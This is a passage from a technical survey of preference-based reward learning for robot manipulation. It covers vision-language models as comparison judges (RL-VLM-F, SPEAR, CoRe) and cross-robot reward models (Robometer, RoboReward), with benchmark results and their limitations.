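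A strict definition of success isn't useful when the robot can't yet meet it. If success had required lifting the cube by 19 cm, all of the PrefPI robot's early attempts would probably have failed, and the labels wouldn't have shown which attempts came closer. A user could still have seen that one lift was higher than another. An engineer could start with an easier standard and raise it after each batch, but somebody would then have to decide each time what counts as better, which users already do when they rank attempts.

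## Comparisons made by machines and reward models shared across robots

Ranking a robot's attempts is easy, but a person has to do it again for every new task. Researchers have tried to reduce this work by using a vision-language model instead of a person to compare images or clips. They have also trained single reward models on recordings from many robots, so that a new task might need no comparisons of its own.

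### A vision-language model as the judge

*RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) keeps the usual training loop but replaces the person with a vision-language model. PEBBLE trains the policy, and at intervals the program picks two random images from the robot's experience. The model receives both images and a sentence describing the goal, then describes and compares the images in free text. The program feeds this text back and prompts the model for a label: the first image is better, the second is better, or there is no clear difference. The program discards pairs with no clear difference and fits a Bradley-Terry reward model to the rest.

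Comparing single images avoids the credit assignment problem because each label applies to one moment. But an image of a cup on a table doesn't show whether the arm lowered it or dropped it.

The researchers tested the method on seven simulated tasks: balancing a pole, three tasks with a robot arm, folding a cloth, straightening a rope and moving a glass of water. For comparison, they trained on labels computed from each task's true reward. The machine's labels worked as well as these or better on every task except folding the cloth. The machine's labels worked better for sweeping a cube into a hole with the arm, possibly because the true reward also included points for grasping the cube, which the task doesn't require.

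Asking the same model to score each image from 0 to 1 worked less well on all seven tasks. When the arm had to open a drawer, most scores were 0, so the reward model learned to predict 0 everywhere. Comparisons therefore seem to suit machines for much the same reason they suit people.

In the three arm tasks, the researchers simplified the judging by making the simulated robot transparent, so that the model could focus on the object. They suggest that image editing could do the same for images from a real camera.

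### What the judge gets wrong

Vision-language models often can't tell similar images apart. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SPEAR*, showed five such models pairs of frames from recorded demonstrations of four arm tasks. When the frames were close together, the models usually declined to answer, and many of the answers they did give were wrong:

| Frames between the two images | No answer | Correct when answered |
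|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 76% | 62% |
| 6–10 | 71% | 85% |
| 11–20 | 67% | 97% |
| 21–30 | 48% | 99% |
| 31 or more | 28% | 99.7% |

The figures for large gaps cover only some of the tasks. The test is also fairly easy, because the frames come from a single demonstration, in which later frames generally show more progress. A robot in training, by contrast, produces many failures that look nearly successful.

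Accuracy is lower on such varied material. In *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemini to compare clips from recordings of simulated robot arms, about half of which were successful. Gemini received the first, middle and last frame of each clip. Its labels matched the true ones 69% to 81% of the time, depending on the task.

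With the prompt from *RL-VLM-F*, the models that Wu, Liu and colleagues used made some errors unrelated to the robot's behaviour. They tended to favour whichever option came last, and sometimes attributed details of one image to the other. Having the model analyse each option separately before comparing them reduced both problems.

Showing the model more of the movement also makes its comparisons more accurate. In *CoRe*, Ni, Lu and Cai (2026) found that Gemini labelled 51.5% of video pairs correctly and 15.0% incorrectly, and gave no preference for the rest. For pairs of single images, the figures were 41.6% correct and 15.6% incorrect. When Gemini stated a preference, it was right 77% of the time for videos and 73% for images.

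If the errors were random, a video query with these results would provide about 0.15 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for an ideal query. About seven such queries would replace one ideal answer, which may be practical when each query takes little compute. But more queries don't correct mistakes that the model makes consistently.

Luu and colleagues dealt with noisy labels in two ways. They dropped the pairs that Gemini labeled equal, which made up 3% to 36% of the data, and they used *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of the policy network during training so that it relies less on individual labels. Both helped slightly, but the gains were often smaller than the variation between runs. They then trained the policy with Contrastive Preference Learning, which doesn't use a reward model. The policy succeeded 70% of the time on average across four tasks, compared with 78% for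 the same method with correct labels, 62% for training with a reward model learned from the same machine labels, and 52% for imitating the recordings.

These results suggest that machine labels can replace a scripted teacher on tasks with a visible goal. They don't show that the labels match what people would choose, because the researchers checked the labels against the tasks' true rewards.

### Deciding which queries are worth their cost

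A vision-language model can be slower than a person. The contractors in 2017 took 3 to 5 seconds per query, while a model with 78 billion parameters in *SPEAR* took about 30 seconds, all of which is wasted if the query produces no answer.

SPEAR therefore trains a small network to predict, from the two images, whether the judge will answer. It ranks each possible query by

$$\text{score} = P(\text{answer}) \times \text{information gain}$$

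Suppose one pair would provide 0.9 bits with a 20% chance of an answer, and another would provide 0.5 bits with an 80% chance. Their scores are 0.18 and 0.40, so the program chooses the second pair, even though an answer to it would be less informative. The program also spreads each batch over different kinds of images so that it doesn't keep asking nearly the same question. The small network keeps training on the judge's responses as the robot's behaviour changes.

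On the drawer task, SPEAR reached a 30% success rate after 960 queries and 9.1 hours, while *RL-VLM-F* needed 1,640 queries and 13.6 hours. SPEAR used about 680 usable answers and *RL-VLM-F* about 730, so most of the saving came from avoiding queries that gave no usable answer, rather than from learning more from each answer.

A separate test on this task used a program that imitated the models' mistakes and refusals. Random queries led to 14% success, and choosing queries only by information gain led to 21%. Choosing only by how likely the judge was to answer led to 70%, and combining the two criteria led to 81%. The results varied widely between runs, but the gap between 21% and 70% suggests that with this kind of judge, asking questions it is likely to answer matters more than asking about whatever the reward model is least sure of.

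SPEAR also has the vision-language model write a rough reward as code, based on measurable distances, to guide the robot early in training. When this reward stops improving, SPEAR switches to the reward learned from comparisons. Across six simulated arm tasks, the full method succeeded 88.9% of the time, compared with 65.1% for *RL-VLM-F* and 51.4% for PEBBLE with a scripted teacher. The gap between SPEAR and PEBBLE probably reflects SPEAR's guided exploration and PEBBLE's need for thousands of answers on arm tasks. It can't mean that machine labels are better than correct ones, because the scripted teacher's answers were always correct.

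The researchers then trained a real arm from scratch to open a drawer, open a window and push a ball. Training converged after 12,600 to 18,200 steps and 500 to 720 comparisons. At about one second per step, that is 3.5 to 5 hours of movement. A person had to reset the object after every 50 steps. The main danger was that the arm pushed too hard, so the researchers limited where it could move and penalised movements blocked by an obstacle.

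### A written reward with a learned correction

*CoRe* uses comparisons for the parts of a task that are hard to write down. Its reward is the sum of two parts:

$$r = r_{\text{code}} + r_{\text{learned}}$$

A language model writes four versions of $r_{\text{code}}$ in each of five rounds. The program keeps the version that best predicts the vision-language model's choices between clips. Choosing the version that completes the task most often could select a bad reward, such as one that leads the arm to drive in a nail with the hammer's handle.

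An image-based network learns $r_{\text{learned}}$ from the same comparisons. The vision-language model also estimates which frames in each clip show the most progress, and training pushes the network to give those frames more of the reward. These estimates are only moderately accurate, so they influence the reward but don't determine it. The program limits each part of the sum to between −0.5 and 0.5.

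Each version had three runs on seven simulated arm tasks:

| Reward | Average success |
|---|---|
| *RL-VLM-F* | 57% |
| Learned part only, without frame estimates | 42% |
| Learned part only | 59% |
| Code only | 83% |
| Both parts | 99.0% |
| The benchmark's own hand-written reward | 99.3% |

CoRe used 500 labels per task, while *RL-VLM-F* used 5,000. A full run cost about 37 cents in model fees. On these tasks, though, the code contributed more than the comparisons. The learned part did better than the code on cloth, rope and water tasks, where the goal is harder to describe with a few positions.

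Ni and colleagues also ran the policies trained in simulation on a real arm, 20 times per task. With CoRe, the arm opened the drawer in 90% of trials, turned a dial in 70% and used the hammer correctly in 80%. The best results among the other methods were 80%, 45% and 35%, respectively.

### Judging text and judging movement

Language-model developers have also used AI feedback for several years. Wang and colleagues point to the 2022 work on *Constitutional AI*, which mixed preference labels from people and a language model. A language model judging an answer can read the same full text that a user would read, and a model that can judge an explanation can usually write one too.

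A vision-language model judging a robot receives only a few images of a physical event, so it may miss a knife digging into a potato between two of them. It can also recognise an open drawer even if it cannot estimate the force needed to open one. It is therefore better at checking results than at judging technique.

A language model can be an unreliable judge of text even though it works in the same medium. It may make the same factual mistakes as the writer, and its errors tend to be consistent. A model that judges a robot's behavior can be wrong in the same way, but its errors also depend on the camera angle, the lighting and which frames it receives.

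### One reward model for many robots

General-purpose vision-language models are trained on few examples of robots failing. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) therefore trained an open model with four billion parameters specifically to score robot videos. They assembled a dataset of 1.06 million trajectories from 21 types of robot, including single arms, two-armed machines and humanoids. The dataset also includes videos of people in kitchens. Different camera views and parts of a long task count as separate trajectories, so the number of independent attempts is smaller. About 140,000 trajectories come from collections that contain failed or partly successful attempts.

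Robometer reads an instruction and one or two videos, each reduced to eight frames. Training adds three losses together:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{progress}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{success}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}}$$

- **Progress:** For each frame, the model predicts how much of the task is done. In a successful video of $T$ frames, the target for frame $t$ is $t/T$, so frame four of eight should score 0.5. The model spreads its prediction over ten intervals between 0 and 1, and cross-entropy measures the error.
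- **Success:** For each frame, the model predicts whether the robot has completed the task.
- **Preference:** The model predicts the probability that the first video does the task better, and cross-entropy again measures the error.

The progress target makes sense for a successful demonstration, but not for an attempt in which the robot picks up a cup, drops it and tries again. The preference loss can use failed attempts without progress labels, because it only requires knowing that a successful attempt is better.

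Robometer also differs from the usual reward model by processing both videos together before predicting a preference. Bradley-Terry training instead scores each video separately and takes the difference. Robometer's rewards come from its progress output, which needs only one video. Training on comparisons improves these rewards because all the outputs share the same network.

The researchers used rules to build the pairs instead of asking people for new comparisons:

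1. **Success against failure.** Both videos have the same instruction, and the successful one is better. If both have partial scores, the higher score wins.
2. **Right against wrong instruction.** Two videos show different tasks, and the model receives the instruction for one of them. The matching video is better, and the other gets a progress target of 0 throughout.
3. **Forward against rewound video.** The program takes part of a successful video and plays some or all of it backwards, so that the robot appears to undo its work. The forward version is better, and the progress targets fall while the video runs backwards.

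Liang and colleagues tested the model on new recordings from three institutions. None of the compared models had trained on these recordings. They covered six types of body, including human hands, and three of the six were missing from Robometer's training data. The researchers used Kendall's $\tau$ to measure how well the final scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts. Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. If there are no ties, a value of 0.64 means that 82% of pairs are in the right order.

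The model scored about 0.3 when trained on progress alone. Adding comparisons that excluded failed attempts raised the score to just over 0.5, and including failed attempts raised it to 0.64. Leaving out any of the three rules lowered the score. Leaving out the rewound videos lowered it most, to 0.48, even though they require no new recordings. Replacing the joint reading of both videos with the Bradley-Terry loss lowered the score to 0.33.

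Liang and colleagues also compared Robometer with *RL-VLM-F*'s method of judging final frames, using GPT-5 mini as the judge. On pairs of attempts that differed in quality, Robometer picked the better one 82.5% of the time and GPT-5 mini 55.5%. Part of this gap may come from pairs that GPT-5 mini rated as equal, and a newer judge given the whole video would probably do better.

### Robometer and RoboReward

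The strongest earlier model in these tests was RoboReward, also from 2026, which learns from scores instead of comparisons and rates the progress in a video from 1 to 5. Its developers fine-tuned models with four and eight billion parameters on about 45,000 trajectories. To get examples of failure, they had other AI models write instructions that a successful video did not fulfil.

Liang and colleagues report that Robometer improved rank correlation by an average of 14% over earlier models. In the ranking test, Robometer scored 0.64, while the two RoboReward models scored 0.50 and 0.47. When the researchers trained Robometer on RoboReward's data, it scored 0.55, so both the training method and the larger dataset seem to matter.

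They also used the models to train robots, testing each resulting policy 20 times. In one experiment, a real Franka arm controlled by π0 had to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on the table. A small added policy learned to steer π0 for about 40 minutes, using the reward model both for scores and to decide when an attempt had succeeded. A second experiment required the arm to put corn in a pot and then put the lid on:

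| Task | π0 before training | With RoboReward | With Robometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl onto the table | 20% | 55% | 85% |
| Corn in the pot, then the lid | 20% | 20% | 70% |

RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the arm moved the wrong object or dropped the corn beside the pot. In the bowl task, 45 of its 51 success reports were wrong, while all 18 of Robometer's were correct. RoboReward's false reports did more damage than slightly inaccurate scores would have, because they ended attempts early and rewarded the failure.

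Across its policy-learning experiments, the study reports success rates 2.4 to 4.5 times those of the best alternative:

| Use of the reward model | Tasks | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by trial and error on the Franka arm | 2 | 2.5 times |
| Learning from a fixed mixture of good and bad recordings | 2 | 2.4 times |
| Choosing recordings for π0.5 to imitate | 2 | 4.5 times |

The alternatives in the middle row were RoboReward and a reward given only for success. In the last row, they also included methods for finding relevant recordings. The ratios look large partly because some alternatives rarely succeeded. The 2.5 in the first row is the average of the ratios for the bowl task (1.5) and the corn task (3.5), while the average success rate only about doubled, from 37.5% to 77.5%. With 20 trials, the lead on the bowl task (17 successes against 11) could be due to chance, but the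 lead on the corn task (14 against 4) is unlikely to be.

The comparison also puts RoboReward at some disadvantage, because its developers designed it to score finished attempts, while Liang and colleagues ran it repeatedly on unfinished ones to get a reward for every step. On RoboReward's own benchmark of final scores, its larger model had an average error of 0.67 points, compared with 0.75 for a version of Robometer trained on the same data and 0.85 for RoboReward's smaller model, which is the same size as Robometer.

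### Progress without manner

Robometer's rules rank attempts by how much of the task the robot completes. If one arm lowers a cup gently and another slams it down without breaking it, both have completed the task, so no rule ranks the gentle attempt higher. The model also receives eight frames of every video, regardless of length. This is meant to keep it from mistaking length for quality, but it also removes most of the information about speed. The Robometer paper acknowledges that the model can't directly detect contact forces or an unstable grip.

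Vision-language models may be somewhat better at judging how a task should be done, since they have learned from descriptions of how people do things. In *CoRe*, their comparisons helped select a reward that discouraged hitting a nail with the wrong end of the hammer. But that is common knowledge about hammers, and a robot can't use such knowledge to work out how fast a particular person wants their coffee delivered.

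The shared model could teach the task, leaving people to compare only how the robot carried it out in successful attempts. Suppose a robot succeeds half the time and a person compares 700 random pairs of attempts. Only about 175 pairs will show two successes. If a reward model first removes the failures, all 700 comparisons can be about how the robot did the task, four times as many. People could also judge speed and care separately, as in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*.

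Liang and colleagues didn't test this combination. The nearest evidence comes from studies with different setups. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* added a reward learned from people to an ordinary task reward, not to one shared across robots. PrefPI used people's choices to change the style of a robot that could already do its task, and strong changes sometimes made the robot fail more often.

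A shared progress score could also conflict with what a person wants. When Robometer was given a video of a robot making coffee and a short instruction, it predicted stalled or falling progress during some necessary steps. A more detailed instruction fixed this. The same problem might arise when someone wants a robot to carry a mug the long way around a laptop, because the arm first has to move away from its target. If the instruction doesn't mention the detour, the progress score may fall whenever the robot takes it, and the person's comparisons would have to outweigh that drop.
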